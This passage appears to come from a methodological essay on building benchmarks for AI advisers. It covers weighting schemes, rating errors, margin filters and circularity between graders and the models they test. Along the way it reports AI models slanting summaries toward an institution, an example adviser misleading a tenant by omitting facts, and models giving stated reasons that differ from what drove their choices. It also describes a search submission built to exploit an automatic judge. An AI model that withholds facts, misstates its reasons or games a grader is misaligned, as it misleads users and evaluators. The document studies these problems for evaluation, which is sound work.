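The answers go round in a circle, so no weights can fit them all. The method measures this inconsistency using the table's principal eigenvector, a set of weights that keep their proportions when the table multiplies them. Each row's entries, multiplied by the weights and added up, equal that row's own weight times a common factor λ. Here the weights are ⅓ each, and λ is 1 + 2 + ½ = 3.5. With perfectly consistent comparisons, λ would equal the number of facts, 3. The consistency index is the excess divided by the number of facts minus one, or (3.5 − 3) / 2 = 0.25. Dividing that by 0.58, the average index for random three-by-three tables, gives a consistency ratio of 0.43. A ratio of zero would mean perfect consistency, and one near 1 would mean the answers were about as inconsistent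 as a random table.

If the ratio exceeds a threshold, say 0.2, the model compares every pair again. This time the prompt includes all its earlier verdicts and reasons, and an instruction not to invent a preference just to remove a conflict. Suppose the model now picks the journey over the street and keeps its other answers.

| | Journey | Lift | Street | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journey | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.49 |
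| Lift | ½ | 1 | 2 | 0.31 |
| Street | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0.20 |

The journey's row gives 1 × 0.49 + 2 × 0.31 + 2 × 0.20 = 1.51, about 3.05 times its weight, and the other rows give the same factor within rounding. The consistency ratio falls to 0.05. It stays above zero, even though the ranking makes sense, because the journey counts twice as much as the second item, and the second item twice as much as the street. This implies that the journey counts four times as much as the street, but the table allows only a ratio of 2. The new table replaces the old one because its consistency ratio is lower.

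Flat A now has a weight of 0.49 and Flat C has 0.31 + 0.20 = 0.51, so Flat C wins narrowly. But this result depends on the ratio of 2, which the researcher chose. With a ratio of 3, the same judgements give weights of 0.58, 0.28 and 0.14, and Flat A wins by 0.58 to 0.42. As with labels, the researcher chooses how far apart the weights are, using the order the model gives.

This matters less for Yang and colleagues' purpose. They took six collections of paired AI responses, each pair with a label for the better response, and counted how often the weighted criteria gave that response the higher total. Accuracy hardly changed for ratios above 2, but it is an average over many pairs, so the ratio could still change the result for a close pair. The table below averages their results over the six collections.

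| How the criteria got their weights | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 73.0% |
| Direct numbers | 73.2% |
| Labels, as used by Gunjal and colleagues | 74.5% |
| Average of repeated direct weights | 74.5% |
| Lower weights for overlapping criteria | 74.7% |
| Pairwise comparison with re-comparison | 75.7% |

Pairwise comparison beat direct numbers in all six collections, by 1.3 to 3.9 percentage points. Direct numbers were hardly better than giving every criterion the same weight. The gain seems to come from asking about each pair separately, since accuracy fell to about 74% when the model compared all the pairs in one prompt. However, Yang and colleagues chose the ratio and the consistency threshold separately for each collection, which gives their method some advantage. The method in the row for overlapping criteria ignores importance and only stops similar criteria from earning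 credit repeatedly, yet it did better than labels and averaged weights. Counting the half-hour journey twice may therefore do more harm than misjudging how much it matters.

The method is expensive, because each round takes K(K − 1) calls for K facts. Three facts need 6 calls, and twenty need 380.

Other results are less favourable to pairwise comparison, and suggest that averaging several direct scores can make up much of the difference. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, wrote 200 artificial cover letters with known features, such as years of experience, and tested how well a model's scores recovered them. For the same set of features, the average correlation with the true features was 0.85 for pairwise scores, 0.79 for single direct scores and 0.87 for averaged direct scores. The averaged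 scores cost almost twice as much and were slightly worse at distinguishing between features. On real online debates, pairwise and direct scores predicted about equally well which argument would change someone's mind.

### Weights inferred from choices

The last method doesn't mention importance. The prompt is simply "Which flat is better for this tenant? Answer A or B." The researcher repeats it for hundreds of pairs with different features and finds the weights that best explain the answers. The usual tool is logistic regression:

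log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ βⱼ · dⱼ

Here p is the probability that the model chooses A, dⱼ is how much better A is than B on attribute j, and βⱼ is the weight of that attribute. The constant β₀ measures any tendency to choose an option because it is labelled A. Each product βⱼ · dⱼ is a contribution, in the sense used in the previous section. If A's shorter journey contributes +1.5 and B's lift and quiet street contribute −0.7 and −0.5, then, ignoring the constant, the sum is 0.3 and the model should choose A about 57% of the time.

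Bradley-Terry regression is a close relative that gives each option an overall strength s:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + b))

Arnaudo and colleagues' version includes the term b, which absorbs a preference for whichever option comes first. If a flat's strength is the weighted sum of its attributes, the two formulas are the same. A researcher can also apply Bradley-Terry to facts instead of flats, to turn answers like "the journey matters more than the lift" into strengths. The more reliably one fact beats another, the further apart their strengths are.

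These estimates need plenty of data. When Sun and Zhang used one choice per price, their estimates of price sensitivity averaged −8.75, although the true value for the model was −0.46. With token probabilities in place of choices, they got −0.47 from the same number of runs. The options' attributes also have to vary independently. If every cheap flat in the sample is far from the office, a regression cannot separate a preference for low rents from a preference for long journeys. *From Weights to Words* (2026) calls this a fundamental challenge in learning preferences from real choices. Its method describes the inferred preferences in plain language and lets people correct them. In experiments with moral dilemmas and films, the corrections made its predictions more accurate.

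Researchers who invent the options can avoid the problem by combining every feature with every other. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* did this with 10,800 freelancer profiles and 16 project descriptions, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored all 172,800 matches. Because the answers were scores instead of choices, ordinary linear regression could recover the weights. A freelancer with too little experience scored 2.25 points lower than a strong candidate, one with no track record on the platform scored 1.2 lower, and one with quite different skills scored 0.7 lower. Having a bachelor's degree instead of a master's lowered the score by only 0.06.

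A weighted sum of the features accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores. A more flexible method that allows features to interact accounted for 93%, so Gemini's scoring was close to what the additive rule assumes. The weights could be found even though the scores fell in a narrow range.

The weights are easy to misread, however. Freelancers lost the 2.25 points for having one year of experience when the project required five, and a shortfall of one year would presumably lose them less. Freelancers who charged less than the client offered also lost points, because the model treated a low rate as a sign of inexperience. A rating model could similarly treat a low rent as a sign that something is wrong with a flat, and the researcher would see only the low score. When the model ranked freelancers side by side instead of scoring them one by one, it relied more on matching skills and on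 social and demographic characteristics, so weights from a scoring task may not carry over to a choice task.

### Scores that predict choices and misstate reasons

Freedman and Toni compared three of these sources of information: a model's choices, its scores and the reason it gives. In each of their three subjects (drugs, policies and software), they fitted the logistic formula to 400 of their four-attribute problems and tested it on another 100.

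Each problem came in four versions, which combined two attribute orders with two ways of labeling the options, and each model answered every version three times. That makes 4,800 answers for fitting and 1,200 for testing in each subject. The models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each run with more reasoning and with less or none, for a total of eight settings. All are small models, so the results may not hold for the largest ones.

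The models chose an option and named the attribute that mattered most. In a separate conversation, they gave the scores from 0 to 1 described earlier. The researchers coded the low, medium and high levels as −1, 0 and 1 and fitted the formula to the choices. They then identified the "driver" of each choice, the attribute that contributed most towards the option the formula predicted.

The formula matched 80.4% of new choices, compared with 69.2% for giving all the attributes equal weight and 63.4% for counting the attributes on which each option was better, so the models did weight some attributes more heavily than others. Letting the step from low to high count for more or less than twice a single step improved the match by at most 0.1 percentage points, so treating the levels as evenly spaced did little harm.

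The reasons matched less well. The attribute a model named was the inferred driver in 61.0% of cases, ranging from 36.8% (GPT-5-nano on software, with minimal reasoning) to 85.2% (GPT-5-mini on policies, with more reasoning). The summed scores agreed with the formula's choice 76.7% of the time, but the attribute with the largest score was the driver only 61.3% of the time.

The models could easily tell a relevant attribute from an irrelevant one, and only had trouble deciding which relevant attribute had mattered most. In two control versions, Freedman and Toni replaced one attribute of the drugs with something irrelevant, either the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. The models named the irrelevant attribute in no more than 0.3% of cases and gave it the largest score in no more than 1.3%.

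One explanation is that a choice depends on the total, while a reason depends on which part of the total is largest. Suppose two drugs have the following true contributions and model scores.

| Attribute | True contribution to choosing A | Model's score, with its sign |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| Adherence | +0.9 | +0.8 |
| Safety | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Durability | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Total | +1.0 | +0.5 |

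Both totals are positive, so both predict A. But efficacy mattered most to the choice, and the scores ranked adherence first. Many sets of weights lead to the same choice, as Dawes's crude formulas also showed, so a correct prediction is weak evidence that its weights are right. Freedman and Toni also took the largest score regardless of which option it favoured, so it could belong to an attribute on which the chosen drug was worse. Some of the mismatches therefore come from how they defined a match.

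Near-ties account for more of the mismatches. If efficacy and adherence contribute almost equally, it hardly matters which one the model names. In the quarter of cases where the two largest contributions were closest, the named attribute differed from the driver 42.0% of the time, and the highest-scoring attribute differed 55.3% of the time. In the quarter where the driver was clearest, these figures fell to 11.0% and 18.8%, but the mismatches there are harder to excuse.

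The inferred driver is only an estimate, so the model's stated reason might be the correct one. Freedman and Toni tested this on 314 cases in which the two disagreed. The model changed its choice in 59.2% of the cases when they removed the information about the inferred driver, and in 36.0% when they removed the attribute the model had named. The inferred weights were therefore better overall, though not in every case. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) allows a more direct test by using invented characters with five known weights between −100 and 100, so researchers can compare a model's account of its weights with the actual numbers.

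The more consistent method is not necessarily the more accurate one. Across different versions and repetitions of the same problem, the options implied by the scores agreed with one another 83.8% of the time, while the models' direct choices agreed 73.3% of the time. But the option most often favoured by the scores matched the formula's prediction in 73.8% of problems, compared with 87.0% for the most frequent direct choice. Part of that gap is expected because the researchers had fitted the formula to direct choices.

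The reasons people give can also be more consistent than the weights researchers infer from their choices. In Chen and colleagues' study of AI answers, the reasons people reported correlated between 0.55 and 0.76 across random halves of the data, far more than the inferred weights did. The reasons were also informative, since someone who gave factuality as a reason usually thought the chosen answer was more factual. When each person makes a limited number of choices, a stated reason may be the better guide. A model can make thousands of choices, so researchers who want to know why it prefers one flat have less need to rely on its scores or its explanation.

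## From scored statements to choice tasks

A researcher with a few hundred scored statements about flats still has to turn them into pairs of flats, each with a reference answer. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Have a generating model write statements about flats for a stated tenant and goal.
2. Remove statements that repeat or contradict one another.
3. Have a rating model score each statement against a fixed baseline, without seeing which statements will end up together.
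4. Combine the statements into pairs of flats whose totals differ by a chosen margin.
5. Record the flat with the higher total as the reference answer.
6. Balance the number and length of the statements, and vary which flat comes first. If this changes any statements, recalculate the totals.
7. Check whether a simple shortcut, such as counting the favourable statements, finds the reference answer.

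The statements are quick to write but take work to check. For *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) wrote 160 scenarios in which an institution wants something from the people it is informing, such as a health plan that wants a family to enrol. GPT-5.5 then wrote three favourable and three adverse facts for each scenario. The researchers reviewed all 960 facts and kept only those that were realistic, could affect the decision, clearly counted for or against it, and didn't repeat another fact. They changed 1.7% of the favourable facts and 6.7% of the adverse ones.

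GPT-5.5 wrote the six facts for each scenario together, so it could avoid contradictions. Researchers who draw statements from a larger pool have to check each combination for contradictions. For example, "fourth floor without a lift" and "step-free access" are each fine alone but can't describe the same flat.

A pool of twenty statements can produce 387,600 different pairs of flats, with three statements per flat, if every combination makes sense. But each statement appears in 30% of those pairs, so a single bad score can affect a large part of the answer key.

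The rating model shouldn't see the final pairs because it might decide which flat it prefers and then choose scores to match. When Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had a model rate product quality for *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, they similarly hid the prices, which the model could have taken as a sign of quality. *Reading Too Much into Context* hid both the prices and the required specifications from the model that wrote the product reviews, so the reviews couldn't hint at the correct product.

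Part of the benchmark in *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent that decides for a user falls for manipulative claims. This part separates the information by having a model write it in a fixed order, starting with the user's requirements and three options, then the honest evidence, and finally the misleading evidence. The reference answer depends only on the requirements and the honest evidence.

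With the pairs hidden, the prompt has to supply the baseline, such as a twenty-five-minute commute.

### Looking for shortcuts

A tested model can find the right answer for the wrong reason. For example, if the better flat usually comes first, a model that always picks the first flat will do well. Huang and colleagues spread the correct option evenly over the three positions, so always picking the first option succeeds only a third of the time. Sun and colleagues present every pair in both orders and keep the descriptions within five words of each other in length.

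Some differences are harder to remove. In *JANUS*, favourable and adverse facts have almost the same average length, at 9.5 and 10.0 words. But 26.7% of the adverse facts contain numbers, compared with 16.7% of the favourable ones, so a model could take a number as a weak hint that a fact is adverse.

Researchers can test for shortcuts by programming them and measuring how often they succeed. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025), which uses rankings by human experts as its reference, includes a baseline that puts all the numerical attributes on a common scale, adds them up with equal weights and ignores the text. If such a crude rule matches the reference as often as a language model does, the task is a poor test of the model's judgement. For the two flats, counting favourable statements gives a tie. Always picking the lower rent gives the wrong answer for this pair but could still give the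 right one for most other pairs.

Another check is whether a second model can tell what a text is supposed to convey. Giannouris and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 70B each scenario with one unlabelled fact, and it correctly identified the fact as favourable or adverse 95.0% of the time. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) had a model write advice recommending one of two options on the basis of a particular value, such as achievement. GPT-4.1-mini then read the advice without being told the intended option or value. The study kept advice only if GPT-4.1-mini identified both correctly and rated the advice as clear and decisive. It identified the option in 71 of 72 cases and the value in 68. These checks are good evidence that a statement pushes the choice in the intended direction, but the additive rule also depends on how far the statement should push it.

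### How rating errors reach the answer

Suppose each impact score is the true value plus a random error, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The variance of each error is then 1. When the researcher subtracts one flat's total from the other's, the six variances add up to 6, so the gap has an error with a standard deviation of √6, or about 2.45. If the true gap is m, the probability that the scores favour the wrong flat is

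P(reversal) = Φ(−m / √6)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Averaging five independent ratings of each statement divides the variance by five, which brings the standard deviation of the gap down to about 1.10.

| True gap | Reversed with one rating per statement | Reversed with five ratings averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 18% |
| 2 | 21% | 3% |
| 3 | 11% | 0.3% |
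| 5 | 2% | Less than 0.01% |

Even a one-point error on a scale from −5 to 5 gives the wrong answer for a third of the pairs with a true gap of 1, when each statement is rated once. Adding statements makes wrong answers more common unless the gap also grows. With ten statements, the answer is wrong for about 38% of pairs with a gap of 1.

These figures assume that the errors are independent, but often they aren't. Suppose the rating model scores every statement one point too high. If each flat has three statements, both gain three points and the gap stays the same. But if Flat A has four statements and Flat B three, Flat A gains one point more than Flat B. Underrating drawbacks causes the same problem when one flat has more of them than the other. It is therefore best to give both flats the same number of advantages and the same number of drawbacks, which also prevents the task from being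 solved by counting them.

An error about one topic doesn't cancel out. Suppose the tenant cares only half as much about her commute as the model's ratings imply. The walk to work should then score +2 instead of +4, and Flat B's commute −1.5 instead of −3. Flat A's total falls to 2 and Flat B's rises to 4.5, so Flat B wins by 2.5 instead of losing by 1. The model overrated Flat A by 2 points and underrated Flat B by 1.5, and both errors favour Flat A. Averaging more ratings from the same model wouldn't remove the error, and it would recur in every other pair of flats with different commutes.

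### What a wide margin costs

One way to protect the answer key is to keep only pairs with a wide margin. Suppose the true gaps within possible pairs are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 3, and each statement has one rating with the random errors described above. The key is then wrong for about 22% of all pairs. Keeping only pairs whose totals differ by at least 5 reduces this to about 2%, but discards four out of five pairs.

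The remaining pairs are also closer than their scores indicate. Their scored gaps average 6.8 points, while their true gaps average about 4.1, because a pair is more likely to pass the filter if random errors widen its gap.

The pairs that disappear are mostly the hard ones, such as a choice between a slightly cheaper flat and a slightly quieter one. These are the choices on which people are most likely to want advice and a good adviser is most likely to differ from a mediocre one. If two advisers both get 98% on the easy pairs, the researcher doesn't know which one to ask about a close decision.

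Requiring a wide margin gives little protection against errors in how the model rates a topic, and can even favor tasks that contain them. Suppose a short commute should be rated +2 and a long commute −2, but the model rates them +5 and −5. If the flat with the long commute is 5 points better on everything else combined, it should win by 1 point. Instead, the flat with the short commute wins by 5, and the task passes the filter.

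Under a strict standard, correct choices can go uncertified even when the true preferences are known. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), a shopping agent serves an artificial shopper with an exact utility function chosen by the researchers. The agent asks which of two features matters more, considers every set of weights that fits the answer, and calculates how much worse each possible choice could be than the best one. It certifies a choice only if this worst-case loss is at most 0.05. The sponsor's product really was best in 16 cases, but the agent certified only four of them after this question. Knowing the order of two weights was usually not enough to rule out a larger loss.

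Instead of discarding close pairs, researchers can report results separately for narrow and wide margins. They can also count the points that a choice loses instead of marking it right or wrong. Choosing the second-best flat then loses few points if it is nearly equal to the best one.

### Testing an adviser with the six statements

Suppose an AI adviser knows all six statements but tells the tenant only that Flat A is on a quiet street and that Flat B's rent is 15% lower. The quiet street scores +2 and the lower rent +4, so a tenant who follows the scores chooses Flat B. Over all six statements, Flat A totals 4 and Flat B totals 3, so she loses 1 point by choosing Flat B. Both of the adviser's statements are true, so a fact-checker would find no errors.

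The adviser can put Flat B ahead by hiding just one statement: the ten-minute walk, the quiet street or Flat B's commute. Now suppose Flat A also has a garden worth 3 points, which widens its lead from 1 point to 4. No single omission then puts Flat B ahead, though hiding the walk produces a tie. An adviser that hides one statement at a time could therefore look harmless on a benchmark with wide margins but cause many wrong choices on one with narrow margins.

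The loss of 1 point is only as reliable as the scores. If each score has the random error assumed earlier, there is more than a one-in-three chance that Flat B was actually better, in which case the adviser helped. An average over many tasks is less sensitive to random errors, but an error in how commuting is scored would still distort it.

The loss can be calculated exactly in an artificial game. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses a model from economics in which an adviser sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a receiver who can't see the number. The receiver wants to choose an action as close to the number as possible, while the adviser wants an action that is higher by a fixed amount. If the number is 0.5 and the fixed amount is 0.2, the receiver should choose 0.5 and the adviser would like 0.7. The best action is clear, but the game leaves out the problem of deciding how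 much a quiet street is worth.

The flat example also measures only what the adviser leaves out, and *JANUS* suggests that models rarely mislead this way. Giannouris and colleagues had 12 model configurations summarise the six facts for the person making the decision, once under neutral instructions and once on behalf of the institution. When the models wrote for the institution, the share of favourable facts they included fell from 99.3% to 98.9%, and the share of adverse facts from 99.6% to 98.5%. Order and wording changed more. Favourable facts came before adverse ones more often, by about 11 percentage points on average, and every configuration used more flattering language. For example, one summary described a maximum annual cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900".

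The additive rule can't detect either change, because a statement has the same score wherever it appears and however the adviser words it. To measure the harm, researchers would have to show the summaries to people, or to a model that stands in for them, and record their choices.

Giannouris and colleagues asked two people to compare 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which was which. They named the institution's summary as the one that gave too favourable an impression in 56% of their judgements on the 25 pairs with the highest distortion scores, and in 14% on the 25 pairs with the lowest. The scores therefore track something readers notice, though nearly half of the judgements on the highest-scoring pairs did not single out the institution's summary.

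*JANUS* relies only on whether each fact is favourable or adverse, so errors in impact scores can't affect it. But when it measures omissions, it treats all facts on the same side as equally important, so leaving out a minor fee counts as much as leaving out that the plan doesn't cover ordinary care outside its network. The benchmark also includes no judgement of whether the family should enrol, so it can show that a summary is slanted but not that it led to a worse decision.

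### Who decides what counts as correct

Studies differ in which person or model sets the reference and in how much checking they do. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) is a useful contrast because it uses model-made scores but leaves the final judgement to people. The table compares its design with those of *JANUS*, the shopping study, *Loyal Agents* and the code-review experiment by Hudson and colleagues.

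| Study | What a model supplied | What served as the reference | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giannouris and colleagues | Six facts per scenario | The same model's neutral summary; no option is correct | Researchers reviewed every fact |
| Sun and colleagues | Products, prices and quality scores | Predictions from a theory of human choice; no option is correct | Researchers audited 10% of the quality scores |
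| Chen, Thomas and colleagues | Alternative actions and scores for three features | Judgements by 1,554 people | No one compared the scores with human ratings |
| Huang and colleagues | Requirements, options and evidence | A decision on which two models agreed | Three people reviewed a sample of 60 tasks |
| Hudson and colleagues | A label for the better of two programs | The model's label | Hidden tests had to agree with it |

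In the shopping study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated 100 products and wrote five versions of each, from budget to luxury. One version of a fishing reel has a graphite body and three ball bearings and costs $29.99, while a better version has an aluminium body and six ball bearings and costs $69.99. GPT 5.4 rated the quality of each version from 0 to 100 five times, and the researchers averaged the ratings. They used a different model so that Claude wouldn't grade its own work, although the two models' scores correlated at 0.96. The researchers' audit confirmed that better descriptions got higher scores and that larger differences in quality produced larger gaps in score.

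They then paired neighbouring versions, which gave 400 pairs, or 800 questions with each pair shown in both orders. Each question asks whether to buy the cheaper or the better version. The answer depends on how much money a point of quality is worth as well as on the quality scores. If the better reel scores 20 points higher and costs $40 more, it is worth buying only for someone who would pay more than $2 per point. Sun and colleagues didn't need a correct answer, since they were studying how a shopper's situation, such as buying a treat or replacing a worn-out item, changes what models choose.

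Their scores also show how a margin filter could distort a set of tasks. The average quality was 30.4 for budget versions, 54.6 for economy, 72.9 for midrange, 84.8 for premium and 89.8 for luxury, so the gap between neighbouring tiers shrinks from 24.2 points at the bottom to 5.0 at the top. A researcher who required a gap of 10 points would keep most pairs of budget and economy versions but probably lose most pairs of premium and luxury ones. The averages alone don't show whether luxury versions really differ less from premium ones or whether GPT 5.4 had too little room near the top of the scale to separate them.

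Chen, Thomas and colleagues studied what people infer from everyday behaviour. In one story, two people at a food truck take bites from the same burrito. Llama 3.3 70B lists other things they could have done, such as fetching a knife to divide it. It then scores each action from 0 to 6 on how well it satisfies their goal, how much effort it takes, and how much it exposes them to each other. The researchers rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1 and combine them as

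U = w₁ · desire · goal − w₂ · effort − w₃ · exposure · (1 − intimacy)^γ

so that sharing a burrito costs close friends less discomfort than it costs colleagues. The formula predicts what an observer would conclude about the pair's relationship, how much they wanted the food, and how hard it would have been to find a knife.

The model supplies the scores, but the researchers estimate the weights and γ from people's answers. The resulting predictions correlated at about 0.99 with people's average judgements in scenarios not used in the fitting. The researchers saw no need to compare the individual scores with human ratings, because they were comparing theories that all used the same scores.

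The correlations support raw impact scores less strongly than they appear to. If Llama gave every action half the exposure score it should have, the fitting could double w₃ to compensate, but an answer key that adds up raw scores would keep the error. The correlations also compare averages over 16 scenarios, so mistakes about single scenarios can cancel out, whereas an answer key has to be right about each pair.

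The researchers ran the generation and scoring 20 times and included the variation between runs in their predictions. This part of the method would carry over well to choice tasks. Someone with a set of flats could rebuild the answer key 20 times and flag the pairs whose reference answer changes.

Huang and colleagues' tasks do have a correct option. They kept a task only if two models independently chose the same option and agreed on which requirements each option met. Three people then reviewed 60 of these tasks. They all gave the same verdict on the reference decision, the option both models had chosen, in 85% of cases, but in about nine tasks at least one reviewer disagreed with the others about whether it was right.

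### Choosing between two faulty programs

Hudson and colleagues had a better way to check their answer key, because they were comparing computer programs, which they could run. They wanted a model to give a weaker judge the few facts it needs to choose between two programs. These facts were unit tests, small checks that a program gives the right output for a given input. The judge saw the tests and each program's results, but not the programs themselves.

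The prompts that worked best described a game between two advisers. The first proposes a set of tests and earns more if the set is short. The second may add tests, and if these change the judge's choice, the second adviser wins a bonus and the first receives a penalty. An adviser who mentioned only the quiet street and the lower rent would receive the penalty, because a rival could add the ten-minute walk, which would put Flat A ahead by 6 to 4. In the experiment, Claude Opus 5 only proposed the first set of tests, and Claude Sonnet 5 was the judge.

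The programs were answers to 164 short Python problems, written by the Code Llama family of models. Hudson and colleagues kept those that passed at least half of the available tests, which left 1,189 correct programs and 2,507 faulty ones. They paired faulty programs with each other. Pairing a correct program with a faulty one would have made the answer key certain, but a single failed test would then reveal which one was faulty, because a correct program cannot fail a valid test.

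This made the task harder but left it without an obvious answer key. A program that fails more tests isn't necessarily worse, since it might fail five because it mishandles empty lists, while another program fails only two but gives wrong answers to ordinary inputs. Someone has to judge how serious the faults are, just as a person choosing a home has to weigh the commute against a new kitchen.

Hudson and colleagues used Claude Fable 5.1, a stronger model than the judge, for this job. Fable compared each pair twice, once in each order, using criteria similar to the judge's. The researchers dropped a pair if Fable was unsure, if its choice changed with the order, or if it chose the program that passed fewer hidden tests.

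With this answer key, they could measure how useful the proposed tests were. A plain request produced almost 14 tests on average. Prompts with strict instructions to be brief cut this to just under two, but the judge then chose less accurately. The descriptions of the game led to better choices than the ordinary prompts, with fewer tests. With one of these descriptions, which produced 2.5 tests on average, the judge chose correctly 86% of the time (95% confidence interval 81% to 90%). When the judge could also see the code, its accuracy was 85%, which was no clear difference.

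The filter makes the labels much more trustworthy than Fable's judgement alone. It keeps a label only if the hidden test results and Fable's judgement both support it, and the two are likely to be wrong in different ways. The test results are observations, so they can expose a mistake that Fable would repeat in both orders. Fable's judgement guards against simply counting failures, which would make five failures with the same cause look worse than two serious ones.

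But the filter also removes the pairs in which weighing the faults would matter most. If Fable picks the program with five minor failures over the one with two serious ones, its choice disagrees with the hidden tests and the filter removes the pair, even if Fable is right. In every pair that remains, the better program is the one that passes more hidden tests. Someone with all the hidden results could get a perfect score by counting passes, without considering how serious any fault is. The judge couldn't do this because it saw only a few tests, but the 86% still doesn't show how well it can weigh one kind of fault against another.

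The experiment also leaves out the pairs on which Fable was unsure, so it has the same gap as a set of flats with wide margins. Hudson and colleagues used an actual margin in a separate experiment on training models to propose tests. When both programs were faulty, they counted the judge's choice as right or wrong only if the programs' pass rates on held-out tests differed by a large amount.

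## Circularity: when the answer and the thing tested share a source

Circularity arises when the reference answer and the model being tested depend on the same source, so agreement between them is poor evidence that either is right. Suppose a rating model gives short commutes too much weight, so that Flat A becomes the reference answer although Flat B would suit the tenant better. If the same model then takes the test, it will probably choose Flat A for the same reason, and the benchmark will mark it correct. A model that weighs the commute properly will choose Flat B and lose a mark.

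### How a copy outranks a better model

Suppose a reference is right on 80% of two-option tasks, and a tested model is also right on 80% but makes its errors independently of the reference. Both are right on 64% of tasks (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). Each task has only one wrong answer, so they also agree when both are wrong, which brings their agreement to 68%. A model that makes exactly the same errors as the reference agrees with it on 100% of tasks. A model that is right on 90% of tasks, with independent errors, agrees with the reference on 74% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), so it ranks below the model that shares the reference's errors, even though it is more accurate.

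In general, if the reference is right on a share a of the tasks, the tested model on a share b, and both are wrong on a share w, then

agreement = a + b − 1 + 2w

With w fixed, raising accuracy by one percentage point raises the result by one point, while raising shared error by one point without changing accuracy raises it by two. The table applies the formula to 100 tasks, with the reference wrong on 20 of them.

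| Tested model | Right | Wrong together with the reference | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average model, independent errors | 80 | 4 | 68% |
| Better model, independent errors | 90 | 2 | 74% |
| Average model that shares some errors | 80 | 8 | 76% |
| Perfect model | 100 | 0 | 80% |
| Worse model that repeats all the reference's errors | 70 | 20 | 90% |
| Exact copy | 80 | 20 | 100% |

An average model shares four errors with the reference by chance. Sharing eight is enough for it to score higher than the better model. The perfect model scores only 80% because it disagrees with the reference wherever the reference is wrong. Researchers normally see only the last column, where the perfect model scores lower than one that is wrong on 30 tasks.

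### How errors come to be shared

Circularity arises most directly when one model writes the statements, scores them and takes the test. It can also arise when different models do these jobs, if they belong to the same family (built by one company in a similar way) or learned from the same text. If a rating model has information about what its scores are for, it may adjust them accordingly. Researchers can add to the problem by keeping only the tasks on which a model is consistent with itself.

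Filtering by self-agreement makes the answer key a little more accurate, but it leaves in the errors that the rating model makes every time. If, out of 100 pairs of flats, the model always picks the right flat in 70, always picks the wrong one in 10, and picks at random in 20, its key will be right on about 80% of pairs. If the researchers run the model ten times and keep only the pairs with ten identical answers, nearly all the random picks disappear, and the key is right on 70 of the remaining 80 pairs, or 87.5%. If the same model then takes the test, its answers will match the key on all 80 pairs, including the 10 that are wrong. An outside check, like the hidden tests in the code-review experiment, can catch these errors.

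In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash invented 200 names for fictional cities and then compared them in pairs. It had written the names in themed runs, such as four in a row based on the seasons. It favoured some of its themes, including mythology and ancient cities, and rejected others, including medieval trades, under nearly all of 50 wordings of the question. A model that writes statements about flats could likewise produce a run of facts about transport and then rate transport facts highly, so that one preference would determine both what the pool contains and how much each item counts. Gemini might have liked the same names in someone else's list, so the experiment doesn't show that it liked these themes because it had invented them.

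### What happened in search evaluation

Some of the clearest measurements of circularity come from research on search engines, where the search engine being tested and the model that grades its results both predict which documents are relevant to a query.

Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023) warned in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* that a model that both ranks documents and judges the ranking would get inflated, possibly perfect, results. Systems that work differently, for example by matching keywords, might be penalised. They also considered two replies. The first is that the judge may need too much computation to run as a search engine, but this stops being true once someone uses it to reorder only the top few documents. The second is that the judge may have information the search engine lacks. If people have to supply that information, the human work remains,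 and if a machine collects it, the search engine could collect it too.

TREC is a long-running series of search evaluations that normally rely on human assessors. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, 2024) compared the assessors' judgements at TREC 2024 with those of UMBRELA, a tool that has a language model grade each passage. The two sets of judgements ranked 77 submissions from 19 teams in much the same order, and the study concluded that the automatic judgements could replace the human ones.

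Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, disagreed, partly because of a submission built to exploit the automatic judge. It collected passages from 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them, and then had a model compare the best ones in pairs. The submission ranked fifth under automatic judging and 28th under human judging. The assessors had judged only 27 queries, so chance may explain part of the gap, but the gap was in the direction the submission's makers had planned.

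Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team used the judge as a component, by reordering all the submissions according to UMBRELA's grades. This improved the results even according to the human assessors, but the automatic measure exaggerated the improvement. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, twelve systems scored above 0.95 on the automatic measure but between 0.68 and 0.72 on the human judgements.

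The reordering also reduced the agreement between the automatic and human rankings of the systems. Kendall's tau measures this agreement as the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Among the best 60 systems, tau fell from 0.84 to 0.63. Among the top five it was −0.40, meaning the two methods disagreed about seven of the ten pairs. Circularity doesn't explain all of the disagreement near the top, because tau among the best 20 systems was only 0.51 before the reordering and fell to 0.44. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) presents the same simulation and also concludes that a high score from such an evaluation is not believable.

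The same could happen with advice about flats. An adviser might give better advice after consulting the rating model, but an answer key made by that model would overstate the improvement.

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, tested whether a judge favours model-based rankings even when the judge and the ranker are different models. They took 100 passages for each query and sorted them in several ways, including by the human assessors' labels. The table shows the quality of two of these rankings on the 2019 queries, on the same scale from 0 to 1.

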